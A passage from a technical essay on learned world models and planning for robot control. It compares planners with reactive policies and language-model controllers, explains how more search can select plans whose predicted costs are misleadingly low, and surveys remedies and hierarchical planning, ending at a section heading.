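Sobal and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, made a fairer comparison in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They gave planners and reinforcement learning methods the same kind of data, recordings of simulated navigation without rewards. The reinforcement learning methods included goal-conditioned ones, which train a policy to reach any goal it is given as input. The planners used the PLDM world model. The researchers then varied the amount and diversity of the recordings, and how competent the recorded behaviour was.

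Model-free reinforcement learning did best when there were plenty of high-quality recordings. The planner did better when data was scarce, when the layout was new, and when it had to combine parts of different recordings into a route that none of them contained.

This is the best support for the whole argument, because the policies received goals as inputs and learned from comparable data. It also narrows the fourth premise, since goal-conditioned policies fall behind in new layouts and on poor data but do not fail at new goals in general. It is uncertain how far this carries over to robots that handle objects, because DINO-WM's planner performed best under changed conditions in navigation and worst in object handling.

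An older paper, however, concluded that planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hamrick and colleagues switched MuZero's planning on and off at different stages, in tasks that included simulated control, Atari games and Go on a small board. Planning was most useful during training, where it gave the policy better targets to learn from and led the agent to more useful experience.

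AlphaZero plays far worse without its search, but it searches with the exact rules of chess, which remain correct in every position. MuZero learns its model from the same experience as its policy, and it uses that policy to choose which moves to examine. In an unfamiliar situation, the model and the policy may both be wrong. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC partly avoid this problem because their encoders learned from images and videos far outside the task. The two findings are compatible if the benefit in new situations comes mostly from how widely the model has learned, and search is the way to use what it learned.

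### A planner that puts a policy back on track

A policy can fail more often on a familiar task when only the starting conditions change. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested π₀.₅, a well-known robot policy that takes in images and instructions, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated kitchen tasks. π₀.₅ succeeds in 98.0% of episodes under the usual conditions. Success fell to 72.6% when the researchers changed the arm's starting pose, which also turned the camera on its wrist, and shifted the objects on the table.

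That is a real weakness, although "reactive policies fail" overstates it. The policy still finished nearly three quarters of its tasks.

Crosby and colleagues then added a planner, without changing the policy or looking inside it. The policy acts by default. A monitor estimates whether it is still on course to finish, and when the estimate is poor, the planner takes over for a short stretch and hands back control. The estimate comes from a learned value V, trained on 200 recorded attempts by the policy at each task, with only the final success or failure as a label:

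V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that followed s, γ is a number slightly below 1, and l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and +1 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, for example, the completed state gets −0.8, the state before it −0.62 and the one before that −0.458. A state from which the policy never finishes keeps the value 1. A low value therefore means that this particular policy is close to success.

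The monitor averages the last three estimates and compares the average with a threshold, which starts high and falls to about zero over the first 120 frames. If the threshold were near zero from the start, the monitor would interrupt nearly every episode early on, when even a successful attempt is far from finished.

When the monitor triggers, the planner takes the policy's next ten proposed actions and uses the cross-entropy method to search for better ones nearby. It scores each candidate sequence by predicting the resulting states with a small world model of 29.6 million parameters and adding up V over those states. To avoid the jittery plans that Yin and colleagues noticed, it varies the actions only in the 13 directions that account for nearly all the variation in the recorded movements. The planner searches only for a state from which the policy can complete the task.

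The planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% across ten tasks, removing about a third of the failures. Each task had 300 paired trials. On a real Franka arm, the same method raised the success rate of a different kind of policy, a diffusion policy, from 40% to 60%. One round of planning on the arm took 108 milliseconds, fast enough for the robot to keep moving.

This is a weaker test of new situations than it looks, because the 200 recorded attempts came from the same range of disturbed starting positions as the final trials. These positions were new to π₀.₅ but familiar to the monitor and the planner. An obvious alternative is to train the policy further on its own successful attempts. Crosby and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because many companies now offer strong policies without releasing the weights. Their method beat the offline reinforcement learning and safety-filtering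 methods they compared it with.

Even so, the design uses its planner only over short distances, where the earlier experiments found that planners do well. The policy supplies the long sequence of skilled movements. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner needed people to break such a sequence into steps using pictures of intermediate goals.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Octo was a weak baseline by the standards of 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released that November, is a much stronger policy. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it a vision-language-action model, which puts it in the same family as the direct policies RT-2 and OpenVLA.

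In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), two models shared the work: Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The model that chose the movements is therefore best classed as reactive. Gemini Robotics ER may have partly planned the order of the steps, so the whole system is harder to classify.

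The 96% comes from a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took. The situation was only partly new. 宋 reports that Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's maker Apptronik, attributed the model's improvement to a few weeks of additional training, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. This is good evidence that a reactive system can do useful factory work after training for it. Assran and colleagues instead tested their planner in a laboratory where it had received no training.

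The policy's progress on delicate handling is harder to reconcile with the fourth premise. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists gains over the previous model in DeepMind's own tests. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. These tasks involve continuous contact with objects, where planners with learned world models have struggled most. Anyone arguing for planning has to allow that a policy that fails today may only need more training.

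### Language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models are a different case because they are not built for a particular robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test on ten simulated household and industrial tasks. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten more scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and details, such as another melody to play on a toy piano.

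OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time on the piano, on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Almost all the models failed to load a dishwasher. Across all the models and 90 episodes, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

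These systems are neither clearly reactive policies nor clearly planners. They act by writing and running code, and they can look at the result and write more, which differs both from a single pass through a policy network and from V-JEPA 2-AC's search over a world model. A language model might compare possible outcomes in its reasoning, or write a program that does so, but we can't tell from a success rate whether it did. The 61 episodes therefore do not show that either reactive policies or planning works better.

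They do weaken the argument in another way, because the system copes with new rooms and layouts after five practice runs and without a purpose-built world model. The premises suggest that the way to cope with new situations is to learn such a model for the robot and search over it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into one index, finds something similar. In November 2026 language models took the top two places in the index, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. They were still slow, and the most capable systems cost the most to run.

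The advantage holds only for some kinds of task. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models clearly beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space on RoboColiseum, a simulated test from autumn 2026. All four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring.

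The same tests measured the value of checking the result of each action. Without feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. The feedback gave the robot the benefit that a planner gets from replanning, without an explicit world model. In a smaller test without the record of earlier attempts, the robot failed in two of four layouts, where it picked up a block and then kept trying the same unsuccessful placement.

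*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a classical control system at selecting the right object on a real two-armed robot. In the harder version of the test, Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the classical system 30%. When Astra had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version. The test comes from a company blog, each episode cost about $5, and selecting an object depends as much on recognising it as on moving well. Results for a classical control system also can't be assumed to hold for a planner with a modern learned world model.

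### The comparison still missing

None of the robot results from late 2026 directly compares a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC with a policy like Gemini Robotics 2.5 or a language model like Astra. Their published scores aren't comparable, because the robots, the tasks and the amount of practice differ. Sobal and colleagues controlled the data, but only in simulated navigation. The systems that Assran and colleagues compared on real arms had different encoders.

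A fair test on real robots would give the planner and the policy the same frozen encoder, recordings and goal images. The planner would use a predictor trained on the recordings to search for actions, while the policy would be trained on them to move towards the goal. Testers would then change the starting position, layout, object or camera, one at a time. Present evidence suggests that the planner would do better when the layout changed and there were few recordings. The result with new objects is much harder to guess, since both the predictor and the policy would have been trained on different objects.

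The test would be more informative if it included a third system, a policy trained on V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions, much as the Dreamer systems train theirs. Assran and colleagues suggest training such a policy to give the planner a better starting point. If the policy acted alone and did as well as the planner in new situations, the world model, rather than planning at inference time, would explain the planner's success, and a robot could get most of the benefit without planning for 16 seconds before each movement.

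## Why more search can produce worse actions

A planner that searches more finds plans with lower predicted costs. Some of these plans are better, but others only look better because of errors in the world model or the cost function. The planner chooses by predicted cost alone, so it can select either kind.

### How choosing the best plan magnifies errors

Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 10, and each prediction of that cost has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares 10 plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will be about 1.5 too low on average. With 100 plans the gap is about 2.5, with 1,000 about 3.2, and with 10,000 about 3.9. This happens even though the predictions are right on average across all the plans. Smith and Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006, and *SAFER* (2026), a paper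 on self-driving cars, applies the idea to planners that search a world model.

The planner's forecast is wrong in this example, but its choice does no harm because all the plans are equally good. If the true costs also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors and independently of them, half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. With 100 plans, the chosen plan's predicted cost is about 3.5 below average and its true cost is about 1.8 below average. With 10,000 plans, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. More search still leads to a better action here, although the forecast becomes less accurate.

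More search leads to worse actions when the largest errors in predicted cost are for bad plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a true cost of 100 but a predicted cost of 0, and every other plan is as before. A search over 100 random plans finds such a plan about 9.5% of the time, and a search over 9,000 almost always does. The planner picks such a plan whenever the search finds one, so the expected true cost rises from about 19 with the smaller search to almost 100 with the larger.

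The cross-entropy method (CEM) is less vulnerable to a single plan with an underestimated cost, because it usually returns the average of its best few candidates. But the search can still move toward a region where many plans have underestimated costs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a good enough model could avoid the problem. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, for agents whose behaviour may change from step to step, a model that rates some different policies as equal must also reverse the order of some pair, unless it rates every policy the same. The proof shows only that a reversal exists, and a planner may never come across it. The paper also derives a horizon within which a relaxed version of the problem cannot arise.

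### Three sources of error

Prediction errors grow over a rollout, and a planner's overestimate of its return can grow with them. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners' predicted and actual returns on a simulated navigation task. Every planner overestimated its return, by about 2.1 with a horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 with a horizon of 30. Much of the overestimate probably comes from the critic, whose training favours good outcomes, but the increase with the horizon is consistent with the effect of growing prediction errors.

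A planner can also try action sequences unlike any in the training data. Yin and colleagues improved CEM by holding each action for five steps, and made the same change to the Nevergrad planner, which carries out the single best-scoring plan instead of an average. Nevergrad then solved 6 of 24 Push-T tasks, down from 11. The median plan had a predicted cost of 0.132 but reached a state with a cost of 0.535, and 35.4% of the five-step movements fell outside the range of the training data. CEM solved 21 of the tasks, with only 0.7% of its movements outside that range and predicted costs almost equal to the actual ones.

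Finally, the cost can be wrong even when it is computed on true states. Latent distance, for example, is wrong when it levels off far from the goal. A learned measure of human welfare could have the same fault.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) separates the effects of faulty predictions from those of a faulty cost. Zhang and Li took the final 64 candidates from a small CEM search in each of 144 episodes, ran them all in the simulator, and rescored them using the resulting images. Their error measure is 0 if the cost always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random choice. With the JEPA-WM model on PointMaze, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.06 when the true images replaced the predicted ones, so the predictions were at fault. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of the fault lay in using latent distance as the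 cost.

On Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, the predictions were again the main problem. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 112 short tasks from recorded demonstrations, so a working plan was known for each. When a successful plan was compared with a failed one, the successful plan had the lower cost 94% of the time if the cost was computed from the images actually reached, but only 54% of the time if it was computed from predictions, little better than chance. The known working plans had a typical predicted cost of 0.58, although their real cost was 0. The plans CEM chose had a lower predicted cost, 0.32, but most of them failed.

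### Chen's experiment and larger ones

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied only the amount of planning for a single decision. A network with 1,505 parameters improved the plan through repeated updates. Chen tested each of two related world models on eight Push-T scenes, giving 16 contexts. In each context, the agent repeated the same first ten commands, made the next decision with 4, 8 or 12 updates, and used 8 updates for every later decision.

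Planning succeeded in 9 contexts with 4 updates, 8 contexts with 8 updates and 7 contexts with 12 updates. The extra updates turned no failures into successes. Both lost successes came from the same scene. With one model, 4 updates produced a successful plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, while 8 or 12 updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 but led to failure. With the other model, the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5, and the attempt then failed.

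This is a clear example of a lower predicted cost going with a worse result, but it is only one scene out of eight. Chen says the cause could be the predictions, the cost, unfamiliar actions or a later decision. The planner was also weak, solving 8 of 16 scenes in a separate test, while LePlanner, an existing learned planner, solved all 16.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, ran a much larger test with 16 combinations of world model and task. For each combination, they used practice episodes to find a smaller search that was very likely to stay within two percentage points of the full one. They then compared both searches on 100 new episodes. The smaller searches used 30% as many candidates on average. They succeeded more often than the full search in eight combinations, equally often in four and less often in four.

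Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is the result for INTACT, a model that starts its search from a plan proposed by a learned policy. On Reacher, it succeeded in all 100 episodes with 300 candidates per decision but in only 85 with 9,000. The short search may have stayed close to a good proposal that the long search moved away from, although the experiment did not test this. On Push-T, more search helped the same model up to a point. In the practice episodes, it solved 83% with the policy's proposal alone, 88% with 384 candidates, and 96% with either 2,400 or 9,000.

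The table compares smaller and larger searches across the studies. The figures from Zhang and Li are for agents that plan only once.

| Study | Model and task | Amount of search | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | JEPA-WM, Push-T | 320 → 9,000 candidates | 12.5 → 67.4 |
| Zhang and Li | JEPA-WM, PointMaze | 320 → 9,000 candidates | 61.8 → 77.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | DINO-WM, Push-T | four times as many candidates | 64.6 → 72.9 |
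| Jia and colleagues | DINO-WM, Metaworld | four times as many candidates | 40.2 → 38.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | JEPA-WM, Metaworld | four times as many candidates | 24.1 → 30.4 |
| *How Much Planning Is Enough?* | Fast-LeWM, Push-T | 2,400 → 9,000 candidates | 89 → 95 |
| *How Much Planning Is Enough?* | INTACT, Reacher | 300 → 9,000 candidates | 100 → 85 |
| Chen | two related models, Push-T | 4 → 12 updates, one decision | 56 → 44 |

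More search usually helps when the planner has barely searched. After that, it often makes little difference, and occasionally it leads to worse actions. Extra search can be wasted because a lower predicted cost may not mean a lower real cost. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the size of this change had almost no relation to the change in real cost. On Push-T, where the model predicts better, the two changes were correlated.

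Jia and colleagues also let the models choose among recorded action sequences on 168 further Metaworld tasks. On the tasks where DINO-WM ranked the sequences most accurately, giving it more sequences to choose from raised success from 47% to 63%. On the tasks where it ranked them least accurately, giving it more sequences lowered success from 42% to 32%.

The search method may also matter. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tracked the predicted and true distances to the goal while planners worked on 50 PointMaze problems. With gradient descent, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not, so the gap between them kept growing. With CEM, there was almost no gap. However, the study of optimism on the navigation task found no evidence that adding gradient steps to a sampling planner made its forecasts more optimistic, so model errors do not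 always affect gradient planners more.

### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is to search less. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* reports that on one task this cut planning time from 34 to 11 seconds per episode. But the right amount of search varied from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget, so users have to run practice episodes to find it for each model and task.

**Replanning** limits how long the agent follows a mistaken forecast. In Zhang and Li's tests with the full search, it raised JEPA-WM's success rate on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0%, but made almost no difference on Push-T (67.4% against 68.1%). Replanning requires extra computation and cannot undo an irreversible step. If the cost function is wrong for true states, each new plan will have the same fault.

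**Uncertainty penalties** steer the planner away from outcomes that the model cannot predict reliably. Engineers usually train several world models on the same kind of data and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The planner then minimises

average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three models predict costs of 5, 5 and 5 for one plan and 0, 3 and 6 for another. The averages are 5 and 3, and the standard deviations are 0 and about 2.4. Without a penalty the second plan wins. With λ = 1 its score rises to about 5.4, and the first plan wins.

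A strong penalty also rules out good but unfamiliar plans. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports this trade-off for a walking robot's policy trained inside a world model. A stronger penalty brought the imagined reward closer to the reward in simulation, but it also lowered the imagined reward.

Disagreement between models can also fail to warn of prediction errors. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three copies of DINO-WM's predictor on Push-T and measured how well their disagreement tracked the error in the block's predicted position. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead but had fallen to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout. A planner needs a usable error estimate for the whole rollout.

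They then made the simulated floor slippery. Prediction error rose to 2.8 times its previous level, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. The predictors used what past images contained but almost ignored how the block had moved between them, so none of them could detect the new floor and their predictions did not diverge further. Comparing each prediction with the next real image did reveal the change, but only after the robot had acted. The three copies had much less training than the published model, and the study covers one task. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about predictions would not detect a cost that is wrong for true states, because all the models could predict the same state and the cost could still score it wrongly.

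A system can stay near the training data by starting its search from recorded actions, or by reusing recorded actions without the model. For each new situation, Jia and colleagues looked up recordings in which the robot's hand had started and finished in similar positions. Carrying out the average of the 30 nearest recordings solved 127 of the 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using a world model to choose among the recordings solved at most 87, and starting a CEM search from recordings solved about 100.

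The average did far worse on tasks that need a precise path. It solved only 3 of 64 Wall tasks because the recordings pass through the door at different times. CEM started from recordings solved 59. On Push-T, CEM started from recordings solved 86 of 96 tasks and the average solved 53. But when Jia and colleagues stored the predictor's numbers with only 4 bits each, which made its predictions much less accurate, CEM solved 6 and the average still solved 53. How much to rely on search therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

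Staying near the data removes much of the appeal of planning, because the agent can no longer look for solutions that nobody has recorded. The method also needed many recordings and the hand's final position. Without that position, the average solved 13 of the Metaworld tasks instead of 127.

**Training on the planner's own proposals** aims to correct the model's errors on the actions the planner proposes. The train-test gap paper tests one version, which runs those actions in a simulator and trains the model on the results. Gradient planning improved from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, but stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall. Training with deliberately harmful disturbances, which needs no simulator, raised the three figures to 98%, 92% and 96%. This method also smooths the cost landscape, whereas training on the planner's proposals only added data. To learn from its own proposals without a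 simulator, a robot would have to carry out its mistaken plans. LeCun's advice to adjust the world model whenever a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome has the same drawback.

**Quantilisation** limits how strongly the planner selects. The planner draws plans from a fixed starting distribution and picks one at random from the fraction q with the lowest predicted cost. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. If one plan in 1,000 is bad but has a very low predicted cost, and q is one tenth, the planner picks a bad plan 1% of the time, however many candidates it draws. An ordinary search that takes the lowest-cost plan from 9,000 candidates would pick a bad one almost every time.

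Choosing a random plan from the best tenth gives worse results than choosing the best plan when the predictions are right. If true costs have a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts them perfectly, a random plan from the best tenth has a cost about 1.8 below average, while the best of 10,000 plans has a cost about 3.9 below average. The protection that random choice gives against bad plans also weakens over a long task. With a 1% risk of a bad plan per decision, the chance of at least one in 100 decisions is 63%.

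Tests that picked randomly among planners' candidates give some idea of how much performance is lost in practice. After Zhang and Li's full search, a random final candidate solved Push-T 66.7% of the time, as often as the top-scored one. After a small search, the random candidate succeeded 1.8% of the time and the top-scored one 18.1%. Neither test is true quantilisation, because the final candidates had already been through several rounds of selection, so quantilisation's guarantee doesn't apply.

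A learned policy could supply a better starting distribution than random movements. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested 16 proposals from a learned model in each of 64 situations. Picking a proposal at random succeeded 50.2% of the time and picking the one with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, while a perfect choice would have reached 59.4%. Dropping the learned score would have lowered the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, because the score was barely better than chance at finding the good proposals.

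## What a planner needs for hard problems

Planners with learned world models work best when the goal is a few dozen steps away and most steps bring the agent visibly closer to it. They are less suited to problems such as travelling to another city or solving a difficult puzzle, which can require many more steps or steps that bring no visible progress. A simple search fails on such problems as it does on a combination lock, where a partly correct code gives no sign of being close.

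Suppose the lock has 20 dials with ten digits each, giving 10²⁰ settings. A computer that tries a billion per second needs about 3,200 years to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever a group of five neighbouring dials is right, the computer can solve one group at a time. Each group has 10⁵ settings, so the four groups need at most 4 × 10⁵ tries, which take less than a millisecond. If every dial clicks separately, 200 tries are enough.

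A planner with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, and the number grows with more actions or more steps. If feedback comes only at the end, the search can't tell which partial plans are promising. Discrete structure removes another kind of guidance, because a near miss may be no better than a bad one. On a combination lock, for example, a dial that is one digit out is no better than a dial that is five digits out. Sampling methods such as the cross-entropy method (CEM) do not try every plan, but they need a cost that falls with partial progress. In many real problems, the planner also lacks information. A traveller who does not know whether the trains are running has to prepare for both possibilities.

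Subgoals can provide feedback before the planner reaches the final goal. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, with 10 possible actions at each step. If the planner knows which states it should reach after 5, 10 and 15 steps, it can search each stage separately, which reduces the number of action sequences from 10²⁰ to 4 × 10⁵. If it has to pick each of the three subgoals from 100 candidates, it has 20,200 possible stages to search, or about 2 × 10⁹ sequences. That is still 50 billion times fewer than in a flat search, which treats the whole plan as one sequence.

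A wrong subgoal does more harm than a long list of candidates, because the search excludes every plan that avoids it. If each of three subgoals has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%.

### From a New York office to Paris

In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the state at the top level is "at NYU" and the cost is the distance to Paris. A plan at this level has very few steps, such as getting to an airport and taking a flight. The first step sets the cost for the level below, the distance to the airport. That level plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Going down to the street then becomes the target for a still lower level, which has to get LeCun out of his chair and through the door.

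In the 2022 paper, LeCun breaks down a similar example, a commute to work, to the level of millisecond-by-millisecond muscle control. A twelve-hour journey lasts about 43 million milliseconds, so nobody could plan it at that level from the start. Such a plan wouldn't help anyway, because the right movements depend on obstacles the traveller has not yet seen. The higher levels can leave these details open.

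A high-level "action" in this design is a condition that the lower level's state should satisfy, and a cost module measures how far the state is from satisfying it. LeCun calls this procedure greedy because it fixes the plan at each level before planning the level below. For example, it could choose an airport at the top level that turns out to be hard to reach. He would prefer to optimise all levels together.

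*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests a two-level version, HWM, on a real robot arm. The lower level is the V-JEPA 2-AC planner. The upper level has its own world model, which predicts the state at the end of a stretch of movement. An encoder compresses the movements in that stretch into four numbers, called a macro-action. The upper planner uses CEM to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal picture. It passes the first state it predicts to the lower planner as a subgoal, and the lower planner searches for movements that reach it. Both replan after every step.

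Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC two intermediate pictures when they had it move a cup, but the new test used only the final picture. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The lower-level model was DINO-WM on Push-T and PLDM in the mazes.

| Task | Flat planner | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: move a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Real arm: move a box | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
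| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| New mazes, 5–8 squares to the goal | 100 | 100 |
| New mazes, 13–16 squares to the goal | 44 | 83 |

The flat planner failed in all 100 attempts to move an object because these tasks require a detour. The policy π₀.₅, which received its goal in words and was trained on about 77 times as much data as HWM, moved the cup in 68% of attempts and the box in 36%.

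Longer steps also make distant predictions more accurate. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model makes up to 16 predictions in a row, each with its own error, while the upper model makes one. The lower model was more accurate up to about a second ahead and the upper model beyond about 1.5 seconds, so a planner benefits from having both.

Success in the mazes with the most distant goals fell from 83% to 37% when the upper planner searched over sequences of raw movements instead of macro-actions. Abstract actions learned from recordings are therefore useful, but they are still very different from steps like "take a taxi". HWM cuts the recordings at random points or fixed intervals, so nothing makes a macro-action correspond to a meaningful part of the task.

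### Separate representations for each level

HWM's two levels share one latent representation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own, as co-author LeCun had proposed in 2022. Each level above the first predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. Each level is trained to learn a representation it can predict, which encourages the upper levels to drop details that change too fast to predict.

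In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze that it sees in images. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of its leg pose. This helps a planner whose goal is a place, because the legs swing back and forth as the robot walks and add noise to any distance measure that includes them. A flat planner based on LeWorldModel reached 18% of the goals, while a three-level planner reached 73% with less computation.

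Zhang and colleagues tested whether this gain came from a better measure of distance to the goal or from splitting the route into stages. First, they let the lowest level of the three-level model plan alone but measured its distance to the goal in an upper level's representation. Its success rate was at most 22%, so the better measure explains little of the gain. Three levels that shared one representation reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate, so splitting the route doesn't fully explain the gain either. The two changes seem to work best together.

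The upper levels dropped little detail in tasks where a hand moves an object, because hand and object move at similar speeds. On Push-T, adding a third level made planning much worse, probably because the recordings are short and the three-level model could use only 58% of the training steps available to the flat one. H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical arm. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues have only compared its planned paths with those of human operators in recorded video.

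### When the subgoals are wrong

Adding a hierarchy can also make planning worse. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) left LeWorldModel unchanged and added an upper level that searches over macro-actions. Success fell from 52.7% to 38.7% on Push-T goals 50 steps away, and from 18.0% to 15.3% on goals 75 steps away.

Replacing the upper planner's subgoals with real later states from the recordings raised success at 50 steps to 73.3%, which showed that the lower planner could reach good subgoals and the upper planner was choosing bad ones. The upper planner scored each pair of macro-actions only by the final state, and its search found pairs that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal. But the predicted halfway state had more than four times the error that resulted from the recorded macro-actions. The lower planner then tried to reach a state that might not be possible,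 so extra search did harm at the upper level as it had at the lower one.

Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data, which raised success to 48.7% at 50 steps and 32.7% at 75. Keeping the first list of subgoals for the whole episode, instead of choosing new ones, gave 64.0% at 50 steps but only 22.0% at 75, where the longer list was less reliable. The better method at each distance beat the flat planner.

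*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) removes the upper search. It trains a world model on recordings that include actions but no task labels. It then uses a separate set of task demonstrations, recorded without actions, to train a network to predict which states come next when somebody performs the task. At inference time, this network predicts three subgoals from the current image and an instruction. CEM searches for actions that reach the first subgoal, the robot carries them out, and the network predicts again.

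The table compares two versions of this network with other methods in simulation. The single-answer version always predicts the same subgoals for the same image and instruction, while the sampling version draws different ones each time. For Push-T, the score is the share of the target area that the block covers. The other columns give success rates as percentages.

| Method | Push-T | Kitchen tasks | Walking to objects in a building |
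|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planner with a goal picture | 0.15 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| HWM with a goal picture | 0.41 | 5.3 | 29.3 |
| FF-JEPA, single answer | 0.82 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| FF-JEPA, sampling | 0.76 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.86 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

The methods were tested under different conditions. The planners with goal images had no demonstrations, and in the kitchen they started from different positions. The diffusion policy, a reactive policy, learned from the same demonstrations as FF-JEPA but also saw the actions. It outperformed FF-JEPA on two of the three tasks and took much less time per step. FF-JEPA's advantage is that it can learn a task from video without recorded actions. It also kept much of its performance with one to seven demonstrations per kitchen task.

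Masip and colleagues used only two random seeds and no real robots. They did not test instructions absent from training, and some of the world model's data came from attempts at the same tasks. In their design, the long-range plan comes from a network that predicts subgoals. This network is reactive because it does not compare alternatives, and the system searches only for ways to get from one subgoal to the next. It avoids searching the 10²⁰ plans because people have already shown it a route, so it helps less with problems nobody has solved.

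### Several possible futures, and a memory

In a hard problem, the same action can often lead to several outcomes. In the 2022 design, the world model receives an extra input that represents what the agent cannot know. For a car approaching a fork, this input might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Running the model once with each value gives both futures. With k possible values at every step, a plan of t steps has kᵗ futures, so a 20-step plan with two values per step has about a million. LeCun proposes sampling some of these futures and pruning the rest, then choosing actions with a low average cost, or a low combination of the cost's average and variance.

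HWM and H-JEPA return one prediction for each sequence of actions. H-JEPA can handle some randomness by discarding it. In one test, a second dot moves around the scene and sometimes jumps to a random place, and the upper levels largely stop representing it. This works because the dot doesn't affect the task, but a planner can't discard random events that do, such as a train cancellation when planning a trip.

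Suppose a train takes 30 minutes when it runs, but half the time it does not run and the trip takes 90 minutes in all. A bus always takes 50 minutes. The train averages 60 minutes, so the bus is better. But checking the timetable takes 5 minutes and lets the traveller choose the faster option, for an average of 5 + (30 + 50)/2 = 45 minutes. A planner that predicts only the most convenient future, in which the train runs, would go straight to the station without checking, because in that future checking only adds 5 minutes.

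There are also far more plans that depend on what the agent observes than fixed plans. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 fixed plans of three steps. If the agent can observe one of two things after each step, a complete plan must specify one action for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. That is seven actions in total, so there are 10⁷ possible plans. Replanning avoids listing them all in advance, but it does not enable the agent to recognise that an observation is worth making.

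The agent must also remember what it has observed. LeCun proposes a memory with separate entries for the things in the world. Moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room would change only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms. FF-JEPA's subgoal network has no such memory and receives only the current image and the instruction. In the building, the single-answer version often failed because the robot got stuck against a wall. The image stayed the same, so the network kept predicting the same subgoal and the robot kept walking into the wall. The sampling version predicted different subgoals until one led the robot away. It did just as well when it drew one set of subgoals at a time instead of four, so the benefit came from trying something different at each attempt. Remembering the failed attempts would be a more direct remedy.

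### Judging a partial plan

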